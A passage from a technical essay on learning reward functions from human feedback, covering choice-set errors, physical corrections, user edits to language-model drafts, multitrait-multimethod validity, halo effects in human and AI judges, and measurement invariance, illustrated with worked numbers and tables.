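A learner therefore never does better by mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching than by mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour. The human data were consistent with this. The literal learner did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

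One reason is that people varied. In the teaching group, the teacher model fitted only 70% of people better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell only to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal learner. People must have departed from the model in other ways too.

A more accurate model of people may not solve this, because a model can predict demonstrations better and still lead to worse conclusions about the reward, as Milli and Dragan prove. A model can gain accuracy by better predicting how often people give demonstrations whose meaning was already clear, even if it does worse on the ambiguous ones. A choice model that predicts people's feedback well may therefore be a poor instrument for measuring their values.

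### Options the person never had

With demonstrations, the learner also has to guess the choice set, meaning the options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when it guesses wrong. In the paper's example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging. The other is cheaper and plainer, and contains more peanuts. The customer notices only the flashy pack and buys it.

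We can put numbers on this. Suppose a robot considers two possible rewards:

| | Flashy pack | Plain pack |
|---|---|---|
| She wants more peanuts for less money | 0 | 2 |
| She likes flashy packaging | 2 | 0 |

The robot starts with even odds, and β is 1. If it assumes that she considered both packs, her purchase has a probability of 12% under the first reward and 88% under the second, so the robot concludes with 88% confidence that she likes flashy packaging. But only one pack was actually available to her, and she would have bought it under either reward. Her purchase is therefore not evidence for either reward over the other, and the robot should have stayed at 50%.

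Repetition makes the error worse. After five such purchases, the robot is 99.995% confident. Nothing in the data reveals the problem, because every purchase is one that the robot considered possible. (If she did something outside the assumed choice set, the robot would at least know that the set was wrong.)

Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in small grids with lava. They varied which routes the person could demonstrate and which routes the learner assumed she could demonstrate, then measured how much reward the learner lost compared with one that knew the true set of routes. In most cases it lost nothing, because the mistaken reward it inferred still led to the same behaviour. The average loss depended on whether the best route was available to the person and how the true and assumed sets overlapped.

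If the best route was available to her and the learner's only error was to include extra routes she didn't have, the average loss was −0.04, so the error helped slightly. If the best route was one of those extra routes, the loss was 0.23. The average loss was highest, at 2.06, when the best route was one of the extra routes and the learner also left out some routes she did have. The largest loss in that case was 24.7.

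Those large losses occurred because the learner inferred the opposite of the person's preferences. Suppose all the routes open to her are long and cross lava, and she picks the least bad. If the learner's assumed set of options omits her worse routes and includes shorter ones with less lava that she couldn't take, her choice is the longest route in that set and crosses the most lava. The best explanation for her choice is then that she prefers long routes and lava.

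Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, so that it includes the bad options the person rejected. This guards against a complete reversal only if she had at least two options. The peanut buyer had only one, so assuming a large set misleads the robot about her.

The error can also come from how people understand a task. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests a place to stop. The learner treated the goal as one feature among several, so it also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It interpreted her long route through lava as a rejection of the lava-free route, and lost 0.67.

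For a written demonstration, the natural choice set is every possible reply, including replies the annotator couldn't have written. If she doesn't know that a drug interacts with alcohol, she will leave the warning out of every answer, and the formula counts each omission as a decision against the warning. Comparisons are less prone to this error because the annotator sees both options, though she may still not recognize which one is right.

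### What a push reports

A correction begins with something the system did. In Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and a person pushes the arm when it does something wrong. The researchers assume that the person cares about features of the motion, φ, with weights θ, but also dislikes effort. If u is the force she applies, the reward at each moment is

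$$\theta \cdot \varphi - \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2,$$

where λ sets how much she dislikes pushing. She therefore stops when a further improvement isn't worth the work, and the corrected motion can still be far from the one she wants.

The robot works out what path the push implies and compares it with the path it had planned. If Φ is the total of each feature along a path, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \big(\Phi(\text{corrected path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big),$$

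where α is the size of the step. Any feature that increased gets more weight.

But people can't change one feature at a time. Suppose someone pushes the arm down because it is carrying the cup too high, and the push also tilts the cup. Closeness to the table rises by 0.4 and uprightness falls by 0.2. With α = 1, the robot adds 0.4 to the weight on closeness and subtracts 0.2 from the weight on uprightness, which makes it more likely to spill the coffee. This side effect would average out if people tilted the cup in random directions, but the shape of the arm may make the same push tilt it the same way every time.

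Losey and colleagues simulated a consistent bias, in which the person pulled the cup toward her own body whenever she tried to lower it. The robot at first inferred that its distance from her mattered, and she later had to undo this. She made corrections at an average of 5.24 moments during the task, compared with 3.56 when the robot used a different rule that updates only the feature that changed the most.

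The researchers then compared the two rules in a study where 12 people pushed a real robot arm to correct it. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot learned a more accurate reward by updating one feature at a time. When only the height was wrong, this rule helped keep the angle correct, but the robot learned the height less well. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, so they may have adapted their pushes to it, in which case the rule affected the feedback as well as how the robot interpreted it.

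These rules also assume that the robot knows every feature the person might be correcting. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tested what happens when it doesn't, by recording people's pushes and then removing features from the robot's list. Because a learner with a fixed β had no weight for the feature the person cared about, it made sizeable changes to its other weights, even when the remaining features explained the push poorly.

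A later correction may also repair the side effects of an earlier one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag together. When a person pushes one arm away from an area it should avoid, the arms move closer together and start to squash the bag, so she has to correct that too. Both pushes are deliberate, but the second makes sense only in light of the first, which is another way local independence can fail.

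### Edits to text

Editing a language model's draft is the nearest equivalent. People who use a writing assistant already edit its drafts for their own purposes, so developers can collect these edits without paying annotators.

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) assume that a user's edits are driven by a hidden preference that can be described in words, such as "informal, conversational, short, no closing" for emails to friends. Their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to guess the preference that best explains each edit. When a similar task comes up, the assistant retrieves the earlier guesses and adds them to its instructions. GPT-4 played the user, editing summaries and emails according to preferences the researchers had written. With this simulated user, CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those from the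 alternatives they tried.

A user's edit to a draft can be interpreted in at least three ways. The final text could be a demonstration of what the user wants, or just a version the user prefers to the original. The amount of editing could also serve as a rating, with more changes meaning a worse draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses all three.

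The difference matters when people don't fix everything. Suppose a draft email has four faults, and fixing them would improve it by 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 units of reward. Each fix takes effort that the user counts as a loss of 1.5 units, so she fixes only the first two and sends the email. If a learner treats the result as a demonstration, it learns to reproduce the other two faults. If it treats the result as the winner of a comparison with the draft, it learns that the first two faults were bad and nothing about the rest.

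Misra and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let D be the distance between the assistant's replies and ideal ones, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Let γ be the lowest probability that the user edits a reply into the best possible one. Under their assumptions, the edited replies are at most (1 − γ)D from the ideal. If D is 0.5, replies edited by a thorough user with γ = 0.8 are at most 0.1 from the ideal, but replies edited by a casual user with γ = 0.1 could still be 0.45 away. An assistant that imitates the edited replies will keep whatever distance remains, however many edits it learns from.

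They tested two of the three interpretations on simulated users, leaving out the rating because it was hard to implement. One kind of user edited each draft to satisfy all of their preferences, and the other picked only some of them each time. The table shows how much editing the trained assistants' replies needed, relative to their length. In the tests, the user always made complete edits.

| How the learner treated the edits | Summaries, trained on complete edits | Summaries, trained on partial edits | Emails, trained on complete edits | Emails, trained on partial edits |
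|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| As demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| As comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| As both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Treating edits as demonstrations worked much better for summaries when the edits were complete, as the theory predicts. With partial edits, it was hardly better than no training. Treating edits as comparisons should have been safer, but it made summaries worse when the edits were complete. The reason may be partly technical, since the assistants trained on comparisons tended to repeat themselves and the researchers had to trim their replies.

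In each column, the learners received the same edits from a user with the same preferences, so the differences within a column come entirely from how each learner interpreted and fitted the data. Similar differences between systems trained on real demonstrations and real comparisons wouldn't by themselves show that people had expressed different values.

Treating edits as comparisons can mistake ease of editing for preference. Misra and colleagues assume that if two replies are equally good, and the assistant writes both equally often, users are as likely to turn the first into the second as the reverse. But cutting a paragraph takes a moment, while writing one takes minutes. Suppose users like a reply equally with or without its closing paragraph, but are three times as likely to cut the paragraph as to add it. The shorter version then counts as the preferred one in 75% of the pairs, and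 the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 scores it about 1.1 units higher, only because cutting takes less effort than writing.

### Passages that nobody edited

People may leave text unedited without approving of it. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, however, unedited drafts were approved by design, because GPT-4 first checked whether a draft satisfied the preference and edited it only if it didn't. The researchers added this check because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, even those that already met the preference.

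A real user may leave a passage unchanged because she likes it, but she may also have skimmed it, missed an error, or decided that fixing it wasn't worth the time. If she rewrites the opening of an email and leaves the last paragraph as it was, she may not have read that far, in which case she made no choice about that paragraph.

The best evidence on how often people let errors pass comes from robotics. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm place coloured shapes in matching holes and correct it when necessary. Each person saw 64 attempts. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the others.

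People missed 11% of the poor robot's failures but only 3% of the good robot's. They also interrupted 10% of the good robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2% of the poor robot's. When the arm moved in a direct or easily readable way, people stepped in sooner if the robot was good. The researchers, who had expected people to trust the good robot and leave it alone, suggest that people held it to a higher standard. Approval in other experiments similarly depended on what people expected of a learner.

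We can use these rates to calculate how often an uncorrected attempt was a failure. The poor robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. Each participant let about 5 of those pass, along with about 16 successes, so about 26% of the poor robot's uncorrected attempts were failures. For the good robot, the figure was about 1%. The absence of a correction was therefore strong evidence of success for the good robot and fairly weak evidence for the poor one, although the task and the instructions were the same. The paper advises being more cautious about uncorrected attempts when the robot is good, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

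Participants stood next to the robot, had nothing else to do and believed they would earn more if it succeeded. Someone editing an email between meetings probably misses more than 11% of its faults.

### Six kinds of feedback from one known reward

When two kinds of feedback from real people lead to different rewards, we can't tell whether the cause is different values or different learning methods. A simulation can remove the first possibility by generating all the feedback from each environment's known reward. Metz and colleagues did this in ten environments: six with simulated bodies that learn to move, three with highway driving and one with a robot arm.

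They simulated the four kinds of feedback discussed here and two kinds of description. In a description, the person assigns a value to a group of similar situations and actions, and in a descriptive preference she says which of two such groups is better. Each dataset had 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for the descriptions.

The researchers produced ratings by dividing the range of total rewards into ten equal bands. Comparisons favoured the segment with more reward, and the researchers left out pairs that were nearly equal. For demonstrations and corrections, they trained expert agents on the known reward and recorded what the experts did from the same starting points as the original segments. The same expert segments served as corrections, where they counted as better than the segments they replaced, and as demonstrations, where they counted as better than random behaviour.

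In the movement environments, the rewards learned from most kinds of feedback correlated highly with the true reward. Those learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated least, even though the simulated people all had the same values and made no mistakes in this experiment.

This may be because of how the researchers used demonstrations. Suppose random behaviour is worth 0, mediocre behaviour 5 and expert behaviour 10. If the learner sees only pairs in which expert behaviour beats random behaviour, it could score mediocre behaviour near 0 or near 10 and still fit every pair. Ratings cover the whole range, so they don't leave this gap.

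Metz and colleagues trained new agents on each learned reward and found that a reward's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the agents performed. In Humanoid, where an agent controls a simulated human body, agents reached nearly expert performance with rewards that correlated weakly with the true one, particularly those learned from demonstrations. In Ant, where the body has four legs, the correlation was high but the agents did badly. Demonstrations gave the best results in Swimmer.

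Harmless differences such as potential shaping also lower ordinary correlation, so the STARC distance would better measure how much these rewards really differed. But a reward can also match the true reward closely on recorded segments and still fail on new behaviour that an agent discovers during training.

When the researchers added errors to the feedback, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from demonstrations, which were less accurate to begin with. Averaging the rewards from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind in one environment, HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average single kind in another, Walker2d. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, even when the same reward underlies all the feedback.

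Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) describe a simpler case of the same divergence in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*. Their simulated robot has to reach a goal without breaking vases, and it learned a different penalty from each kind of feedback, even though they assume that people always answer accurately. Much of the difference comes from how the robot interprets the answers. When a person corrects it, the robot marks every action except the correction as unacceptable, so if three of five possible actions are safe, it wrongly rules out two of them.

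These results don't establish whether real people's demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same values. The simulated experts weren't trying to teach, didn't get tired and never tilted a cup by accident, so the simulations leave out some sources of divergence in real demonstrations and corrections. They do provide a baseline. A correlation of 0.5 between the rewards learned from one person's demonstrations and comparisons would be alarming if simulated people with a single reward produced 0.9, but unremarkable if they also produced 0.5.

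Studies with real people rarely allow this comparison. Robotics researchers have collected demonstrations, corrections and comparisons from the same participants, but mainly to find out whether a robot learns better from all of them together. They fit one reward to all of a person's feedback, which assumes that the different kinds reflect the same values. Researchers could instead fit a separate reward to each kind of feedback from each person. Running the same procedure on simulated people with one known reward would then show how much of the disagreement between the fitted rewards comes from the people rather than the fitting procedure.

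## Discriminant validity: can feedback tell one value from another

Suppose researchers fit one reward to an annotator's ratings and another to her comparisons, and the two agree closely. Both might measure her values, but they might also share a bias. If accuracy accounts for 10% of the variation in each set of scores, a liking for confident prose for another 50%, and random error for the rest, the two will correlate at 0.60. Five-sixths of that agreement comes from the liking for confident prose, yet a developer who checked only for agreement would conclude that annotators judge accuracy fairly well.

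Discriminant validity is how well a measure distinguishes its construct from others. To test this, we need scores for a second value. If accuracy scores correlate with warmth scores about as strongly as with other measures of accuracy, they don't measure accuracy in particular.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that a measure can be invalid because it correlates too highly with a measure of something else. In one of their examples, three parts of a 1930s test of social intelligence correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The social intelligence test therefore wasn't measuring a separate ability to deal with people.

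### The matrix and its four criteria

Campbell and Fiske treat every measure as a combination of a trait (their word for a construct) and a method. Accuracy measured by rating is one example. The multitrait-multimethod matrix has a row and a column for each combination, and each cell gives the correlation between two of them. For feedback, the correlations are calculated across replies instead of people.

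| What the two measures share | Campbell and Fiske's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value and method | Reliability | Accuracy ratings, collected twice |
| Value only | Validity diagonal | Accuracy ratings and accuracy comparisons |
| Method only | Heterotrait-monomethod | Accuracy ratings and warmth ratings |
| Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Accuracy ratings and warmth comparisons |

They set four criteria:

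1. Convergence: correlations between measures of the same value by different methods are significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Cross-method: each of these same-value correlations is higher than either measure's correlations with measures that share neither its value nor its method.
3. Same-method: each is also higher than either measure's correlations with other values measured by the same method.
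4. Pattern: the values relate to each other in the same way whichever methods researchers use. If accuracy goes with clarity more than with warmth in ratings, it should do so in comparisons too.

Of Campbell and Fiske's four criteria, convergence is evidence of convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske thought the cross-method criterion was almost too obvious to state, but found that published measures often failed it. They expected most measures of individual differences to fail the same-method criterion.

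The matrix also gives a rough indication of method variance. In their invented example, two traits correlate at 0.51 when the same method measures both and at 0.22 when different methods do. If the measures are equally reliable, the difference comes from the method.

### A matrix that passes and one that fails

Suppose 200 replies each receive six scores. One group of annotators rates every reply for accuracy and for warmth. A second group compares replies on each quality, and a reply's score is how often it wins. A third group corrects factual errors in one pass and cold phrasing in another, and the score is the share of the draft that they leave unchanged. (Demonstrations don't fit here because they don't score an existing reply.)

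In the first version, the intended value accounts for 50% of the variance in ratings, 60% in comparisons and 40% in corrections. Each method's own effect accounts for another 20% to 25%, and the rest is random. Accuracy and warmth have a true correlation of 0.2. Reliabilities are in brackets and same-value correlations are in bold.

| | Rating: accuracy | Rating: warmth | Comparison: accuracy | Comparison: warmth | Correction: accuracy | Correction: warmth |
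|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: accuracy | (0.75) | | | | | |
| Rating: warmth | 0.35 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Comparison: accuracy | **0.55** | 0.11 | (0.80) | | | |
| Comparison: warmth | 0.11 | **0.55** | 0.32 | (0.80) | | |
| Correction: accuracy | **0.45** | 0.09 | **0.49** | 0.10 | (0.65) | |
| Correction: warmth | 0.09 | **0.45** | 0.10 | **0.49** | 0.33 | (0.65) |

Accuracy ratings correlate at 0.55 with accuracy comparisons and 0.45 with accuracy corrections, so the methods converge. Accuracy ratings correlate much less with warmth comparisons (0.11) and warmth corrections (0.09), which meets the cross-method criterion. Their correlation with warmth ratings (0.35) is also below 0.55 and 0.45.

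Accuracy scores from comparisons and corrections correlate at 0.49, which is higher than the correlation between accuracy and warmth within comparisons (0.32) or within corrections (0.33). The numbers are the same for warmth, so all six same-value correlations meet the first three criteria. The pattern criterion requires at least three values, because two values have only one correlation between them, and one correlation can't form a pattern.

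The measures still contain method effects. Accuracy and warmth correlate at 0.35 in ratings but at 0.11 when one score is a rating and the other a comparison. Perhaps neat formatting raises a reply's ratings for both.

In the second version, length accounts for 70% of the variance that accuracy or warmth accounted for in the first. People who rate replies or choose between them favour long ones on both accuracy and warmth. Long replies also look better when measured by corrections, because the same fix changes a smaller share of the text.

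| | Rating: accuracy | Rating: warmth | Comparison: accuracy | Comparison: warmth | Correction: accuracy | Correction: warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: accuracy | (0.75) | | | | | |
| Rating: warmth | 0.63 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Comparison: accuracy | **0.55** | 0.42 | (0.80) | | | |
| Comparison: warmth | 0.42 | **0.55** | 0.66 | (0.80) | | |
| Correction: accuracy | **0.45** | 0.34 | **0.49** | 0.37 | (0.65) | |
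| Correction: warmth | 0.34 | **0.45** | 0.37 | **0.49** | 0.55 | (0.65) |

The reliabilities and same-value correlations have not changed, so a researcher who repeated each measure and checked that the methods agreed would find no difference between the two versions.

Accuracy ratings correlate more strongly with warmth ratings (0.63) than with accuracy comparisons (0.55) or accuracy corrections (0.45). The correlation between accuracy comparisons and accuracy corrections (0.49) also fails the same-method criterion, because accuracy and warmth correlate at 0.66 within comparisons and 0.55 within corrections. None of the six same-value correlations meets this criterion.

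All six still meet the cross-method criterion, but by a smaller margin. Accuracy ratings and warmth comparisons measure different values by different methods, yet they correlate at 0.42. We know that length is responsible because we built its effect into the data. In real data, a correlation of 0.42 could also mean that accurate replies tend to be warm.

Campbell and Fiske accept this limit. Even a correlation of zero can be misleading, because a positive correlation between methods can cancel a negative one between traits. They therefore look for relative validity, meaning how much higher same-value correlations are than the correlations around them. In the first version, the correlation between ratings and comparisons is 0.44 higher when both measure the same value than when they measure different values. In the second version, it is 0.13 higher.

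What counts as a method effect also depends on what the developer wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske note that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be the trait another wants to measure. If a developer wants detailed answers, a preference for length is partly a value and should have its own scores in the matrix.

### Counting passes in a larger matrix

When a study covers more values and methods, researchers usually report the share of tests that pass. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, did this for language models playing particular people. They measured six traits of each simulated person in three ways: a personality questionnaire, choices in a series of scenarios, and open-ended answers scored by another model.

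Six traits and three pairs of methods give 18 same-trait correlations. On their main dataset, the researchers calculated these across 75 simulated people for each of 20 combinations of a model and a way of describing the person, which gave 360 correlations to test. Of these, 99% met the convergence criterion, 79% met the cross-method criterion, 71% met the same-method criterion, and 68% met all three. On two other datasets, 75% and 63% met all three.

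These rates depend on the number of traits in the matrix. With six traits, each same-trait correlation has to exceed 20 others involving the same two methods. If the traits were indistinguishable and the methods had no effects of their own, it would be the highest about one time in 21. In the accuracy and warmth example, it has to exceed only four others, so it would be the highest one time in five. A pass rate of 68% is therefore much harder to reach with six traits than with two.

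The overall rate also hides large differences between traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. Creative imagination met the cross-method criterion in only 33% of its tests and the same-method criterion in 18%, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign of method variance. But the questionnaire places creative imagination and intellectual curiosity under the same broader trait, open-mindedness, and these were the two weakest traits on the other datasets, so some of the failures may reflect a real connection between the two traits.

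### Values that really are correlated

We can work out how strongly two values can be related before good measures fail. Let t be the share of variance that comes from the intended value, m the share from the method, and ρ the true correlation between the values. If the methods are equally good and their effects are unrelated to each other, measures of the same value by different methods correlate at t, while measures of different values by the same method correlate at tρ + m. The same-method criterion therefore requires

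$$t > t\rho + m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho < 1 - \frac{m}{t}.$$

*Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance* (Cote and Buckley, 1987) examined 70 datasets and found that traits accounted for less than half of the variance on average. The meta-analyses that Podsakoff and colleagues collected give average benchmarks of t = 0.41 and m = 0.24. With these averages, the measures fail whenever the true correlation between two values is above about 0.41. Many pairs of values that developers care about are probably more closely related than that, so measures of ordinary quality would fail even if annotators could tell the values apart.

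Correctness and helpfulness are an obvious example, since a wrong answer rarely helps anyone. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of chatbot replies that Nvidia's annotators scored on five qualities. The table shows how well annotators agreed on each quality (weighted kappa) after the researchers filtered the data, and how strongly each quality correlated with helpfulness.

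| Quality | Agreement between annotators | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.060 |

The same people gave all five scores on the same scale, so every correlation in the last column comes from a single method. These data can't show how much of the 0.943 is a real relationship.

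The ratings do show a sign of shared error, however. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three annotators has a reliability of about 0.92 for both helpfulness and correctness. Even if the two qualities were identical, their averages would then correlate at only about 0.92 if their errors were unrelated. The actual correlation is higher, so the errors are probably related. For example, an annotator who misses a false statement may score the reply too high on both. The true limit is probably below 0.92, because the filtering raised kappa.

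Comparing one annotator's correctness score with another's helpfulness score for the same reply would keep one annotator's mistake from affecting both scores. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar approach to old studies of ratings, which treats each rater as a separate method. If the correlation fell by much more than random error could explain, individual annotators' impressions would account for much of the original correlation.

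The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.853 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that it rose in the newer data because factual accuracy matters more to helpfulness once nearly all replies are coherent. But the earlier dataset had only one annotator per reply, while the newer one had several, which reduces random error and would raise the correlation even if people's priorities stayed the same. Both scores were also more spread out in the newer data, which tends to raise correlations.

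The near-zero correlation for verbosity is some evidence that annotators can separate length from helpfulness, but it isn't a demanding test. Verbosity isn't a measure of quality, so annotators who like a reply have no obvious reason to rate it as more verbose. And if they dislike replies that are too short or too long, the correlation could be near zero even though length matters to them.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict all five scores separately, so that it could distinguish verbosity from overall quality. The same approach can do little to distinguish correctness from helpfulness. Those two scores have a correlation of 0.943, so each predicts 89% of the variance in the other. The model could learn how they differ only from the remaining 11%, some of which is noise.

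To learn more, researchers need replies that have one quality but lack the other, such as a true answer to the wrong question, and more than one kind of feedback on each quality. The Chinese painting data meet the second need, with both ratings and comparisons on five qualities, including overall quality. Zhao and colleagues analyse the qualities one at a time and don't report the correlations between them, but the individual judgments they plan to release would fill a matrix of five values and two methods for each category of painting. With 50 paintings per category, a correlation of 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.09, so only large differences between correlations would be clear. Overall quality should also correlate with the other four, so that shouldn't count against the measures.

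### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a general impression of something influences judgments of its particular qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he thought was too high to be true. Campbell and Fiske agree that halo effects exist, but say that clear evidence of method variance requires several traits and several methods. Otherwise, the ratings might correlate because intelligent teachers actually have better voices.

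In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. In the peer ratings, different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, not far below the ratings' reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.89. Ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. This low agreement is partly due to the word-association test, which was unreliable, but the children's ratings still barely distinguished courtesy from honesty.

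Another way to detect a halo is to change one quality of a reply and see whether judgments of an unrelated quality change too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this with chatbots of the time in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Crowdworkers marked whether replies contained errors such as false statements or repetition. Some replies were ones the same model had written for a different request. These were irrelevant, but there was no reason to expect more false statements in them, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

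People still marked the irrelevant replies as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, though neither quality should depend on the request. They didn't report more repetition or refusals to answer. One explanation is that people fall back on their general impression when a quality is hard to check. Agreement between annotators, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors.

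In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They also checked some of the replies for errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive replies. They reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious replies tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Tone therefore reversed the accuracy ranking of cautious and ordinary replies. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, and they knew what the study was about.

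Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality. Different people gave the two scores, so one person's general impression can't explain the correlation. Confident writing might impress most readers, or better replies might be more confident, and Hosking and colleagues don't claim to know which. If confident writing does impress most readers, it could raise both ratings and comparisons, as length did in the second matrix. Ratings and comparisons of accuracy would then agree partly because people favor confident replies in both.

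A simple way to reduce the effect of a general impression is to subtract each item's average across all qualities before calculating the correlations. *EviDial* (2026), a study of AI predictions of depression, did this with nine symptoms and five protocols, subtracting each participant's average. The mean correlation between different symptoms under the same protocol fell from 0.309 to −0.069, while the mean for the same symptom under different protocols fell only from 0.738 to 0.620. But subtracting an average lowers correlations even when there is no halo, and it removes real differences as well as halo. Some chatbot replies really are better than others in every way, and subtracting their averages would hide that.

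### AI judges

Developers now often use language models instead of people to judge replies, and these judges need discriminant validity too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven AI judges could tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They edited the claims, sometimes changing only the style and sometimes changing what the claim said. The verdict should have changed only in the second case. Human annotators decided which edits changed the claim.

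The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, but this stability alone is no evidence of validity, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100%. They changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, though that is almost six times the 5.5% rate for style edits. The researchers derived each verdict by applying a cutoff to the judge's score, so a judge could lower its score in response to a problem without changing its verdict.

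All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim covered more cases, such as "all basins" instead of "this basin", than when it became more certain, for example by adding "substantially and consistently". Unjustified confidence also misled the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, so replacing people with AI judges wouldn't necessarily remove that bias.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for halo effects in AI essay scoring, using hypotheses and methods fixed in advance. To separate halo from real differences between essays, the study used a statistical model to account for essay quality and each judge's strictness. It then measured how strongly a judge's remaining errors on different aspects of an essay correlated. The average correlation was 0.264 for twelve AI judges and 0.148 for trained human raters.

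However, the AI judges had scored Portuguese essays on one set of qualities, and the people had scored English essays on another. When Sunkavalli had AI judges score the English essays on the same qualities as the people, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the AI judges and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37 for the AI judges and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that AI judges have a stronger halo than trained people.

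The human figures rose between the two comparisons even though the raters were the same, because the second analysis included the AI judges in the same statistical model. So halo figures from different studies can't be compared directly. The reversal is less certain than it would be if the check had been planned, since Sunkavalli added it after seeing the first result.

Asking for each quality separately seems to help. When AI judges scored each quality in a new request instead of all at once, the halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The human equivalent would be to have different annotators score correctness and helpfulness. That would stop one person's impression from raising both scores, but a bias that most annotators share, such as trusting a confident tone, could still raise both.

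## Measurement invariance: do all kinds of feedback use the same ruler

An annotator may tell accuracy from warmth in every kind of feedback she gives, but care more about accuracy when she compares two replies than when she writes one herself. She may also demand more for a 4 in March than she did in January. In either case, the same latent reward leads to different answers depending on how or when someone asks her. Measurement invariance is the absence of such differences. Formally, a measure is invariant if

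$$P(y \mid \eta, g) = P(y \mid \eta),$$

where y is the answer, η is the level of the construct, and g is the group, occasion or method. Once we know η, learning g doesn't help us predict the answer.

Taken literally, this can't hold across kinds of feedback, because a choice between two replies and a score from 1 to 5 aren't the same sort of answer. But psychologists usually divide invariance into levels, and the levels do carry over. They start from a straight-line model of each score:

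$$\text{score} = \nu_g + \lambda_g \, \eta + \text{error}.$$

The loading, λ, is how much the score rises with the construct. The intercept, ν, is the score when the construct is at zero. Configural invariance means the same measures reflect the same construct in every group. Metric invariance adds that the loadings are equal across groups, and scalar invariance adds that the intercepts are equal. If people answer in categories, as on a five-point scale, the thresholds between categories replace the intercepts.

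| Level | What has to match across kinds of feedback | What a developer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same features matter in each kind | Use one list of features for all the data |
| Metric | The weights on those features are proportional | Learn the trade-offs between features from pooled data |
| Scalar | Zero points and thresholds match as well | Apply one standard of "good enough", whichever kind it came from |

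Psychologists ask for equal loadings, but proportional weights are enough here, because feedback can't separate the scale of a reward from β.

Two kinds of feedback can meet the metric level and fail the scalar one. Suppose an annotator gives a passing score to any draft with a latent reward above 2, but keeps correcting drafts until they reach 3. Her ratings and corrections may reflect the same trade-offs between accuracy and warmth, yet she would pass a draft at 2.5 when rating it and still correct it when asked to edit.

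Comparisons alone can't test the scalar level, because they contain no zero point. Let 0 be the reward of a message barely worth sending. A strict annotator thinks a kind draft is worth −1 and a curt one −3, while a lenient annotator thinks they are worth 4 and 2. With β = 1, both pick the kind draft 88% of the time. If they could also answer "neither", which would fix the zero point, the strict annotator would do so 71% of the time and the lenient one 2%.

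### Proportional and disproportional weights

Suppose researchers fit a separate reward to each kind of feedback from one annotator and get these weights:

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
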